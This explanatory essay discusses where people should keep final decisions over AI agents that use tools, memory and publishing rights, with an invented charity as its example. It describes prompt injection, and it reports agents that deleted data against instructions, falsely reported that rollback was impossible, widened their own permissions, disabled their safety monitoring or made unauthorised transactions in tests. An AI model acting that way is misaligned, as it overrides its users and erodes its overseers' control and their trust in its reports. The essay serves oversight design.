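# Human oversight of AI agents that use tools, remember and publish: where people should keep the final decision

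## How agents with tools, memory and publishing rights work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, with little or no human direction between steps. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Once a developer connects it to an email account, a shared folder, a bank or a website, its output can send a message, overwrite a document, move money or publish a statement. Human oversight of agents means keeping people in control of such actions. This requires choosing which actions must wait for a person's decision and where in a task the agent should stop, and making sure that the person who decides can still judge independently.

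The example is a small invented charity that lends wheelchairs and other mobility aids in one town. It has a director, a part-time treasurer and about twenty volunteers, none of them programmers. Its assistant is an agent that reads and sends email, edits shared files, pays invoices, posts to the charity's website and social accounts, and keeps notes between sessions.

### The agent loop

Suppose the director types, "Pay this month's invoices and tell me when you're done." The agent then begins a cycle that engineers call the agent loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

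First, the software around the model assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model receives. The prompt holds the developer's instructions, a description of each tool the model can call, a few facts about its surroundings and the director's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, such as a search of the mailbox for unpaid invoices. The software runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. With four invoices now in the prompt, the model might call a tool to read the supplier list in the shared folder, then make a separate call to pay each invoice. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I have paid all four invoices."

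An agent can plan without a separate planning stage. Codex, for example, gives the model a tool for writing and updating a list of steps, so the plan is text in the prompt that the model can change after any result.

The model only requests a payment, and an ordinary program carries it out. This matters for oversight because the program can first check a rule, ask a person or refuse. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says in its documentation that after a refusal the model receives a rejection message in place of the result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So a refusal doesn't necessarily stop the agent. If the bank connection turns down a payment, the assistant might email the treasurer and ask her to make it by hand, which may or may not be what the director wants.

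Developers can also cap the number of passes through the loop or the amount spent on running the model. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in regular use, because without a limit the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. That budget covers only computing costs, so it would not stop the assistant from paying a supplier twice.

The prompt grows with every result, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Near the limit, the software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may drop specific instructions from early in a session. If the director wrote in the morning that nothing should go to donors before the trustees meet, that instruction could be missing from the prompt by the afternoon.

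In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, a file or a web page to make an agent act against its user's wishes. This works because everything the agent reads ends up in its prompt, alongside the user's own request. A loosely worded request can even authorise the hidden instructions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

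### Persistent memory

A model carries nothing over from one call to the next. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, therefore calls today's models "stateless generators". Within a session, the software sends the whole conversation again with each call. To carry information between sessions, an agent needs persistent memory, which is text or data that it stores in one session and reads in later ones. The software adds this earlier text to the prompt, and the model itself does not change.

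Claude Code has two kinds of memory, according to Anthropic's documentation. Users write instruction files, and the agent writes notes. Its notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and deadlines, and where to find other information. The model decides what to save. At the start of every conversation, the software loads up to the first 200 lines of an index to the notes, and the model opens the longer files when it needs them. All of these files are plain text, so the user can read, edit or delete them. The note-taking is on by default when the agent runs on the user's own machine.

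ChatGPT's memory no longer depends on users asking it to save things. The April 2024 version relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, a background process has compiled memories from past chats without waiting for a request since April 2025, and the newest version builds on that process. Users can review and correct a summary. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. A detail can therefore enter memory even if the user neither wrote it nor asked the system to keep it.

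### Publishing rights

An agent's publishing right consists of credentials (a password, a key or a signed-in connection) that let it act through an account, a site or a mailing list. The outside service accepts the credentials and treats anything sent with them as coming from the account's owner.

WordPress.com, a service that hosts websites, gave agents such rights in stages. From October 2025 agents could read a site's content, settings and traffic figures, PPC Land reports, and in March 2026 the company added 19 operations that change the site, covering posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media. These operations are limited by the site's existing roles and permissions, according to Nicastro's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content*. The charity's director could therefore connect the assistant through an account with WordPress's Contributor role, which can write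 drafts but not publish them, and publish the drafts herself.

According to Anthropic's *WordPress* page, where Claude users add the connection, owners set the agent's powers for each site and can also choose whether it asks before each change or works without asking. The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026), by contrast, described the launch as coming with human approval at every step.

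### How people constrain agents

The constraint users meet most often is the permission prompt, an on-screen request to approve or refuse a single tool call. For example, the loop pauses until the treasurer approves or refuses an £85 payment to the printer. Many products add a button that approves every later call of the same kind. Pressing it creates a standing rule, a decision made in advance about a class of actions. A standing rule can allow the actions, require the agent to ask each time, or forbid them.

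People can also write standing rules from scratch, and where they put them affects whether the software enforces them. If the director blocks the delete tool in the software's settings, the program checks that rule before each call, whatever the model produces. If she writes "please don't delete anything" in an instruction file, she has only added a sentence to the prompt. Anthropic says that Claude Code treats instruction files and notes as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance. Wang and colleagues consider relying on the model to obey written text "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". They found that five of the 14 policy mechanisms they classified in commercial products worked this way.

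The user can name the folders an agent may change and the internet addresses it may contact, and the agent then works within those limits without asking. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that automatic approval within such limits cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But the limits may not cover every tool. Bolin points out that in Codex they cover the tool that runs commands on the user's computer, while tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The charity's email, banking and website connections would all be tools from other suppliers, so confining the assistant to one folder would not stop it from publishing a post.

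With plan approval, a person approves the agent's plan once at the start instead of approving many steps along the way. Devin, a coding agent, works like this, and it also stops for someone to review the finished code. But new information may come up after the plan is approved. The treasurer might approve "pay the four invoices" before the model opens the third one, which shows that the supplier's bank details have changed.

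With review afterwards, the agent acts first and a person inspects the result before the work goes any further. Zhou and colleagues list this as a common pattern, along with approval in advance and triggers that halt the agent only when something looks risky. Review afterwards suits drafts and edited files, which the person can still throw away, but it works poorly for emails because they have already been sent.

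Most products combine several of these. Wang and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026 and counted how many let people set each type of limit.

| Constraint | Systems that offer it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Limits on scope (tools, files, networks) | 16 |
| Approval while the agent runs | 15 |
| Written policies | 14 |

The figures show only that a product has the mechanism, not whether customers switch it on or whether it works when they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public documents may also leave out internal safeguards. Many of the 21 are tools for programmers, who can be expected to read a command before approving it. That is harder to expect of staff in an office like the charity's.

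A permission prompt for every action was a reasonable precaution when an agent did five things and stopped. By late 2026 agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a task of that size involves a great many tool calls. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can bring up dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command and call to an outside service. If the treasurer had to approve 300 calls at twenty seconds each, she would spend an hour and forty minutes clicking, mostly on searches and file reads that could hurt nobody. Twenty seconds is also too short to read properly the one email that could do harm. People in that position come to approve nearly every prompt. If somebody has to watch each step, the charity also gains little by giving the work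 to an agent.

So some calls have to go through without a person, perhaps with a second model checking them, and the charity has to decide which.

### A week's work at the charity

In an ordinary week the assistant might do the following:

1. File a signed loan agreement in the right shared folder.
2. Answer an email asking when the charity is open.
3. Change the volunteers' rota after someone calls in sick.
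4. Delete what look like duplicate entries from the donor list.
5. Pay the printer's usual monthly invoice of £85.
6. Pay £2,400 to a wheelchair supplier whose invoice gives new bank details.
7. Save a note for later sessions: "The director is happy for small invoices to go straight out."
8. Correct the opening hours on the website.
9. Send the newsletter to all 1,800 people on the mailing list.
10. Post a photograph on social media thanking a family, by name, for a donation.
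11. Reply in public to a local journalist who has asked, under one of the charity's posts, whether a faulty wheelchair injured a borrower.

Both payments go through the same banking tool, and the thank-you and the reply to the journalist may go through the same posting tool with different text. A rule that only allows or blocks a tool would treat the two payments alike and the two posts alike, even though a person would see differences between them.

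## What final authority is, and why a person should hold it

A careful treasurer would hold back the £2,400 payment and ring the supplier, because changed bank details on an invoice are a common sign of fraud. Whether she gets the chance depends on how the charity has set up its assistant. She has final authority over the payment if she decides whether it happens and the software will not pay without her decision. That comes down to four conditions:

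1. She can refuse. The screen offers a "no", and she is free to use it.
2. The system enforces her refusal. The money does not leave by this route or by another, such as a second payment account.
3. Her decision comes before the effect. The money is still in the charity's account when she decides.
4. She has the knowledge and the time to decide. She can see that the bank details are new, she knows why that matters, and she can spend ten minutes on the phone.

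Final authority also requires the software to treat her silence as a refusal. If it pays after a day without a reply, she has had a chance to object, but the payment can go out without anyone having decided on it.

Many arrangements give people less than final authority. A message that the assistant has paid the supplier only informs the treasurer. If the assistant asks for her opinion but can go ahead whatever she replies, it has only consulted her. Monitoring helps only if she notices a problem in time and can do something about it. A stop button lets her interrupt the assistant when it is a third of the way through deleting donor records, but it is much less useful for a bank transfer, which may be over before she reaches the button. People may also blame her for a bad payment because her name is on the account, even if she had none of these powers.

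### Three test cases

Suppose the treasurer receives a permission prompt every ten seconds. She can block any payment, and no money moves until she answers, but she doesn't have time to check every request. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes this kind of job, in a phrase borrowed from the weapons debate, as "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". She still has final authority over the printer's invoice, because ten seconds is enough to recognise the usual £85, but not over the wheelchair supplier's, which takes longer to check.

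Now suppose the director reads a log each morning of what the assistant did overnight. She has no final authority over the emails, because they have already been sent. But if the assistant can only save web pages as drafts, her morning review still comes before any reader sees them. Whether the review gives her final authority depends on which effect she needs to control and whether it has happened yet.

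In the last case, the director has written "always ask me before deleting anything" in the assistant's instruction file. Nothing enforces a rule that exists only as text in the prompt, so she has no final authority over deletions, even if the assistant has complied for months. Early in 2026, an agent deleted emails from a user's inbox although she had told it to confirm first.

### Meaningful human control

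Philosophers have worked on a broader idea, meaningful human control, which came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted people to keep control of lethal force and moral responsibility for it, but had no detailed account of what that control consisted of. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

They call the first one tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it was only detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. An assistant that pays every invoice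 bearing a known supplier's name could look equally reliable for a year. But it would be responding to the name and not to whether the charity owes the money, so it would also pay a forged invoice with that name on it.

The second condition, tracing, is that one can follow any outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A system can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even when it doesn't respond to those of its operator. Approving each action may not be enough either. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a sound reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whose requests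 tend to come at short notice. The research leader regards mentoring as part of her job and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal shows it, so she could have approved each one and still produced the same pattern.

Checking every action would defeat the purpose of delegating. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge to set out beforehand the agent's purposes, limits, relevant values and conditions for handing a decision back. They want that person to then inspect patterns in the agent's behaviour and revise what was set out. A manager can do some of this informally with an employee, by asking whether she sees why something matters, but Baum and colleagues doubt that a conversation would reliably correct an agent in the same way.

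So final authority over single actions suits cases where one mistake does serious harm, like the £2,400 payment. It does little to prevent harm that builds up through many small decisions.

### The argument from intent

The first argument for giving a person this authority is that the user can say what she intends, while the agent has to guess part of it. An agent's action is right, at least from the user's side, only if it matches her intention, and her written request never states that intention completely. So she should decide whether the action goes ahead.

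Wang and colleagues give five reasons for a position of this kind:

- Requests are imprecise. "Fix this bug" leaves a great deal open, and any check of the agent's actions against those words inherits the vagueness.
- Some of the missing information isn't in the request at all. The right answer may depend on who is asking and why, which no model can work out from the text alone. They cite work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask for clarification raised their success on software tasks by up to 74%.
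- A model that checks another model is open to the same attacks. Text that misleads the agent may mislead the checker too.
- Direct expression is more reliable than inference. Software can enforce a rule that limits reading to one folder without interpreting anybody's wishes.
- All 21 products they surveyed relied on people in some form, and none had adopted fully automated checking of intent.

The last reason is the weakest. Automated reviewers are now in use, and even if they weren't, companies' current products would be poor evidence of what they should sell. The point about attacks is also less decisive than it looks, because forged invoices fooled treasurers long before agents existed. A treasurer has an advantage over a second model because she can call the supplier on a number she already has, which lets her use information the forger doesn't control.

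One objection to keeping the final decision with a person is that models keep improving. Wang and colleagues reply that a better model still lacks information nobody gave it. That is true, but an assistant with access to three years of the director's email already has a lot of that information. Their own paper cites a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It got about one prediction in seven wrong, an error rate that would be tolerable for filing but alarming for payments.

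Missing information gives an agent a reason to consult a person, but it doesn't by itself justify giving that person final authority. That also requires assuming that the agent can't be trusted to notice when it needs to ask. The assumption seems fair for now, at least where a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but it could stop being true if agents become more reliable.

### The argument from accountability

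When an action hurts someone, somebody has to explain it and try to put it right. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't pay compensation or resign, so a person has to answer for what it did. It is fair to make people answer only for things they could control, so that person needs control over what the agent does. On this view, the treasurer should be the one to approve the £2,400 payment because she will have to explain it to the trustees.

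An organisation can easily name a responsible person without giving that person real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the same danger, that human controllers can remain technically in the loop, or legally liable, while unable to steer the system.

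The treasurer with ten seconds per request is in this position. If she approves the forged invoice, the log will show that she pressed the button, but probably not that another request was due ten seconds later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant knowledge, capacity and opportunity may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. They give the example of a pilot, who should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty, and who may be responsible if he skips that check. But he also has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if one of them failed, responsibility can move back to that person. At the charity, it may belong to whoever connected the bank account and let requests arrive so quickly.

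But someone can answer for an agent without approving each of its actions. Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable, which means owing people reasons, from being blameworthy. In their view, a person who deploys an agent has to justify the limits she set and the checks she made, whether or not she was at fault. She can do that even for an email the agent sent without her seeing it. Others have obligations too, including the company that built the system.

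This seems right for most of what the charity's assistant does. If it gives someone the wrong opening hours, the director can explain, apologise and correct the website. But an explanation won't bring back £2,400. When answering for a decision afterwards wouldn't undo the harm, there is a good case for having the person who must answer for it make the decision.

### The argument from legitimacy

The family in the thank-you photograph made a donation, and now their name and faces are about to appear online, though they didn't give the assistant its task. According to the argument from legitimacy, the charity must be able to justify a decision to the outsiders it affects. Part of that justification is that somebody considered their interests and will listen if they object. The family might accept that the charity's director makes such choices, but they never agreed to leave them to a machine,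 so a person should decide.

Some people in the weapons debate go further. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view, held by the Holy See among others, that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control a person's life and death, however advanced the machine is. That principle hardly applies to minor decisions such as updating opening hours, where few visitors would feel wronged to learn that a program had made the change.

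Consent is also a weaker argument here than it first appears, because the family never consented to the director's judgement either. If she glances at the photograph and approves it, they gain nothing they can use, since they don't know she did it. Baum and colleagues emphasise contestability, meaning that affected people can challenge what the agent did in terms they understand. This requires readable records, but those people also need recognised standing to object and the resources to do so.

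The charity could offer that without approving every post, by publishing a phone number and giving whoever answers the power to take a photograph down. This would serve the family equally well whether a volunteer or the assistant had posted it. Legitimacy is therefore mainly a reason to have a person whom outsiders can reach and who can reverse the action. It is also a reason to require approval beforehand when reversal would come too late, for instance because other people may already have copied the photograph. In that case, though, the family's permission matters most.

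### Which person should decide

The arguments support giving final authority to different people. The argument from intent supports giving it to the user who gave the agent its task, the argument from accountability to the person who will answer for the result, and the argument from legitimacy to the people the action affects. The concept of meaningful human control doesn't settle who should have it, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should respond to. They regard that as a question about which norms and values apply in the circumstances.

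A volunteer who asks the assistant to send the newsletter is the user. She knows what she meant to write, but she doesn't have the authority to commit the charity to what the newsletter tells 1,800 people. The charity is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits, and it should let only the director approve sending the newsletter. Otherwise anyone who can type a request can also authorise it.

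The journalist's question about the faulty wheelchair is harder. The director can speak for the charity, but she doesn't know whether the brake failed. If she approves a reply that the chair was safe, she has met every condition except knowledge. Splitting the decision would be better. A technician who has inspected the chair should be able to block any statement about its condition, and the director should decide whether to reply at all. The family should be able to veto the photograph, and the director can still decide not to post a picture they are happy with.

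Each extra person makes a decision slower, and a charity with twenty volunteers can't assemble a panel for every post. One decision-maker is enough when the same person knows the facts, has authority to act for the charity and isn't deciding on someone else's behalf. For payments, that is usually the treasurer. Someone must also answer for the action and give outsiders a hearing. Giving the decision to whichever reviewer catches more errors, human or model, wouldn't settle who has those duties.

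### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal rule on this subject is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and it mostly requires something weaker than final authority. It applies only to high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, requires their designers to make it possible for people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of it must be able to:

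- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The first three powers help give a reviewer the knowledge they need. But a person can reverse an output after it has taken effect, and nothing on the list requires the system to wait for approval. Article 14 requires a wait in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the organisation using it may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national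 law.

A system can count as high-risk if it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is part of a product that already falls under EU safety law, listed in Annex I. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of sensitive areas. Classification depends on the use the provider intends, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. Neither autonomy nor the ability to send email or spend money makes a system high-risk by itself. If the charity were in an EU country, a general office assistant would probably fall outside Article 14, while a system sold for screening job applicants could fall within it.

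As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone, because an amendment that year postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

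### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

Researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries contributed to a consensus report on AI safety after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Its companion volume sets out ten principles for managing agents, and the last is human oversight. Because people can't approve every action in a long task, this principle says they should make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help them.

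Under this principle, an agent also has to earn autonomy. People can relax the approval requirements if it proves reliable, but they shouldn't start by granting it wide freedom and then tighten the rules after an accident.

This is sensible, but a good record is evidence only about the kind of work that produced it. After forty correct payments to the printer, the treasurer can reasonably let the assistant pay that invoice without approval. Those payments are almost no evidence of how it will handle a supplier's new bank details, because that situation never came up. The record also has to come from real checks, since forty payments that the treasurer approved without reading show only that nobody complained.

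The companion volume also acknowledges that its controls are for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, and that it doesn't address agents that competently pursue goals their owners don't share. A clean record would be weak evidence about such an agent, because it could behave well while people were checking and change once they stopped.

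## Which actions should wait for a person

Checking an action properly takes time, so the charity has to choose which actions to check. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends matching the oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. To decide whether an action should wait for a person, the charity can consider five features: whether it can be undone, how much harm it could do, how it affects outsiders, how sensitive the data is, and whether it widens the agent's own powers.

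### Irreversibility

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be about as bad as the harm itself. If the assistant deletes the volunteers' rota by mistake and last night's backup works, the charity can restore the file in ten minutes. But if it emails a borrower's medical details to the wrong family and they read the message, they will still know those details even if the charity apologises and they agree to delete it.

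Some deletions are harder to classify, because a backup makes a deletion reversible only if someone is likely to notice the mistake while the backup still exists. The assistant might delete a donor's record as a duplicate when it belongs to a different person with the same name. If the charity keeps backups for only thirty days and nobody misses the donor until the Christmas appeal, the record is permanently lost.

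An agent is a poor judge of whether its actions can be undone. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on building agent systems, describes how an agent on Replit, a service for making software, erased a live database in July 2025 although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. An agent that counted on a backup that didn't exist would do more damage. Whoever sets up the charity's assistant should test a restore, then list in the software's settings which folders the backup covers.

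Irreversibility can't settle the question alone. Every email that someone has read is irreversible, including the one that gives the opening hours.

### Size of harm

The size of a payment is a natural place to start when deciding which actions should wait for a person, because software can compare amounts easily. A wrong payment of £85 is an annoyance, but one of £2,400 could use up a month's repair budget.

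Other harms are harder to see in the action itself. Suppose the assistant takes a sick volunteer off Thursday's rota by changing one cell in a spreadsheet. She was the only driver that day, and a man leaving hospital was waiting for her to deliver his wheelchair. UT Austin tells programmers to draw the boundary by an action's impact, not its difficulty. For the rota, that could mean letting the assistant change office shifts by itself but having it ask before changing delivery days.

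### Effect on outsiders

The public reply about the faulty wheelchair should clearly wait for a person. Other borrowers may have the same model, and the charity's post may lead them to keep using it.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate websites and desktop programs, advises having the agent ask for confirmation immediately before it sends, posts or submits anything, or otherwise represents the user to a third party. This rule is so broad that it would delay the charity's reply to someone who only wants to know whether it is open on Saturday. It is a reasonable default for a company that knows nothing about the recipient, but the charity knows more and can be less strict.

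The line is also too narrow. If the assistant moves a borrower down the waiting list, no message leaves the office and nothing appears in public. But she waits another month for a wheelchair, and she can't object because she doesn't know about the change. An action should wait for a person if it changes something for an outsider, even if it only edits an internal file.

### Sensitive data

If a supplier's web form asks for a borrower's diagnosis, the assistant should stop before typing anything, because OpenAI's guide counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it. A page can record text before anyone presses "submit". The guide also covers web addresses that contain personal data and changes to who can open a file. A volunteer who thinks of "sending" as pressing a button in an email program could miss all of these.

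The charity's delivery list is a less obvious case. Its names, addresses and dates would be ordinary contact details for most businesses, but everyone on this list has trouble moving around, and the dates show when they will be at home. The courier still needs the list. OpenAI's guide accepts approval in advance if the user has agreed to that specific use of the data, so the director could approve sending names and addresses to this courier for deliveries. That approval wouldn't cover sending them to the printer or sharing anyone's diagnosis.

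### Actions that widen the agent's own powers

An agent widens its own powers when it gains new access, raises a limit on what it may do, or weakens a check on its work. For example, the assistant might make itself an administrator of the website, or raise the amount it can pay without asking. Neither change harms the charity immediately, but later actions can, because they no longer face the same checks. A person should therefore judge each change by the worst thing it would make possible.

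According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the company's browser agent needs explicit permission to modify permission settings or grant authorisations, whichever mode the user has chosen.

The hard cases are those where the agent has a good reason for the action. The courier's booking service might ask for access to the charity's mailbox so that it can send delivery confirmations. Connecting it would help with the task, but it would also let a new program read every email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, similarly, in simulated coding work inside the company, the model sometimes gave automated jobs broader permissions than the task required, or used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI found such overreach, meaning action beyond what the user asked for, to be very rare. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*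 (2026) covers an October 2026 report in which OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

A request such as "get the deliveries sorted" therefore shouldn't count as approval for new access. The person has to approve the access itself.

### Weighing the cost of asking

These features can conflict. The email about opening hours is irreversible and reaches an outsider, yet hardly anyone would want to be asked to approve it. One way to weigh the features is to compare the expected burden of asking with the expected harm from not asking.

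The approach goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wanted the help and another for when they didn't, weighted the two by the probability, and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value. This produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds change with the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted interruption would do more harm, the program needs a higher probability before it acts.

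An agent that already has a task needs a simpler rule in the same spirit. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches.
- c is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the wrong actions that the reviewer misses still go through, so the expected cost is p × L × (1 − d), plus c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

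p × L × d > c.

Asking a reviewer to approve an action takes her time, can delay the work, and risks her refusing a good action by mistake. It can also wear down her attention, which should count when deciding whether to ask. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion volume to the Singapore consensus report, note that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard this wear, known as approval fatigue, as a core weakness.

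The table applies the rule to a newsletter for 2,000 people and to filing one document. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Horvitz.

| Action | p | L | d | p × L × d | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the newsletter | 0.01 | $20,000 | 0.5 | $100 | $5 | Yes |
| File a document | 0.02 | $5 | 0.5 | $0.05 | $1 | No |
| Send the newsletter, weaker reviewer | 0.01 | $20,000 | 0.136 | $27.20 | $5 | Yes |

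The filing is twice as likely to be wrong, but a mistake does so little harm that asking a person first isn't worthwhile. Asking about every document would make sense only if the agent misfiled more than 40% of them.

In the last row, the reviewer catches only 13.6% of bad newsletters, but the review is still worth its $5 cost. It reduces the expected loss per newsletter from $200 to $172.80, while the better reviewer reduces it to $100. At these stakes, even a reviewer who caught one mistake in thirty would pass the test. Since a review can pass the test and still remove very little of the risk, an organisation in that position should also look for ways to reduce p or L. For example, it could send the newsletter to ten volunteers first and to everyone else the next day.

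### Where the rule fails

The rule needs a value for p, and usually nobody has one. LookOut could estimate its probability because Horvitz's team had trained it on about 1,000 sorted messages. A wrong guess also did little more than open a calendar. An office agent does hundreds of different things, many of them too rarely to provide that many examples.

Published test results help less than one might hope. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions telling the model when to stop for the user's approval. These are the rates that OpenAI reports:

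| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower, but the table doesn't show how much lower. It does show that p can vary greatly between models. Even with the policy, the newer model made some unauthorised transactions.

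A rough estimate of p is sometimes enough. At the figures above, asking about the newsletter is worthwhile if more than one in 2,000 would be wrong, and few people would trust an agent to do better than that. For a £200 payment, whether asking is worthwhile would depend on a guess at p. The agent shouldn't supply that guess, because it may be quite confident even when it has misread the request.

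Another weakness is in L. The charity will naturally count its own losses, but if the newsletter names a borrower who wanted privacy, she bears most of the harm. The charity could include her loss, but it would be guessing how much her privacy is worth to her, and a low guess saves it time. She also never agreed to risk her privacy to save the charity time.

Some harms have no sensible price. If the assistant gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner, no payment afterwards puts that right. Governments do put money values on small changes in the risk of death, for instance when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction, but they can do it in public, for risks spread over many people. The settings of an office assistant are a bad place to make that kind of trade. Averages can also mislead when only money is at stake. A 1% chance of losing $20,000 has an expected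 cost of $200, but an organisation with $15,000 in the bank would have to close if the loss happened.

The rule still holds for small steps that add up, because the cost of asking about each one adds up too. But reviewing them together can be worthwhile even when asking about each one is not. Suppose the agent files 400 documents a month, with an expected loss of ten cents each, or $40 in total. Asking about every document would cost $400. If someone instead spends $5 worth of time looking through the whole month's filing at once, and catches half the mistakes in time to fix them, she avoids about $20 in losses.

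Several steps can together cause harm that none would cause alone. An agent could pay £2,400 as thirty payments of £80, each too small to trigger an approval prompt. It could share a list of names with one company and a list of addresses with another, and the two lists combined might identify every borrower. The refused meetings that Baum and colleagues describe, which fell mostly on students, are a similar case. A weekly spending limit would stop the split payments but not a pattern of refusals like that.

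### When a flat rule is better

A flat category rule, such as "Always ask before paying an account we have not paid before", treats every action in a class the same way, whatever the estimated risk. It is the better choice when nobody can estimate p, when outsiders would bear the loss, or when money couldn't repair the worst outcome.

It also resists manipulation. A forged invoice might lead the model to classify a payment as routine, which in effect lowers the agent's estimate of p, but the account number is still new, and ordinary software can check that. The charity also doesn't have to agree on how risky each payment is, which helps because people disagree about risk.

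The alternative is to let the agent decide when to ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as filling in routine gaps and waiting for the user's input on consequential decisions. That is a good habit, but the model judges what is consequential, and the cases that matter most are the ones it misjudges. In a later version of its developer guide, OpenAI advises putting controls in the application and its surroundings as well as in the model's instructions.

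Flat rules produce some pointless prompts. The treasurer will have to approve a first payment of £12 to a window cleaner, for example. A few such prompts are tolerable, but if most of a rule's prompts are pointless, its category is too broad and someone should divide it. "Sending email" covers both telling someone the opening hours and disclosing a borrower's diagnosis, so one rule for all email will not work well. The expected-cost rule is still useful for frequent, familiar, low-stakes actions where the charity has records of how often things go wrong and bears the losses itself.

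### Four tiers

The choice isn't only between asking and not asking. Each action can go into one of four tiers:

- Act freely. The agent goes ahead, and the software keeps a log that nobody has to read.
- Act and report. The agent goes ahead and tells a named person, while there is still time to undo the action.
- Ask first. The software holds the action until a named person gives sign-off, meaning explicit approval of that particular action before it takes effect.
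- Never delegate. A person carries out the action. The agent may help to prepare it, but has no tool or credentials for completing it.

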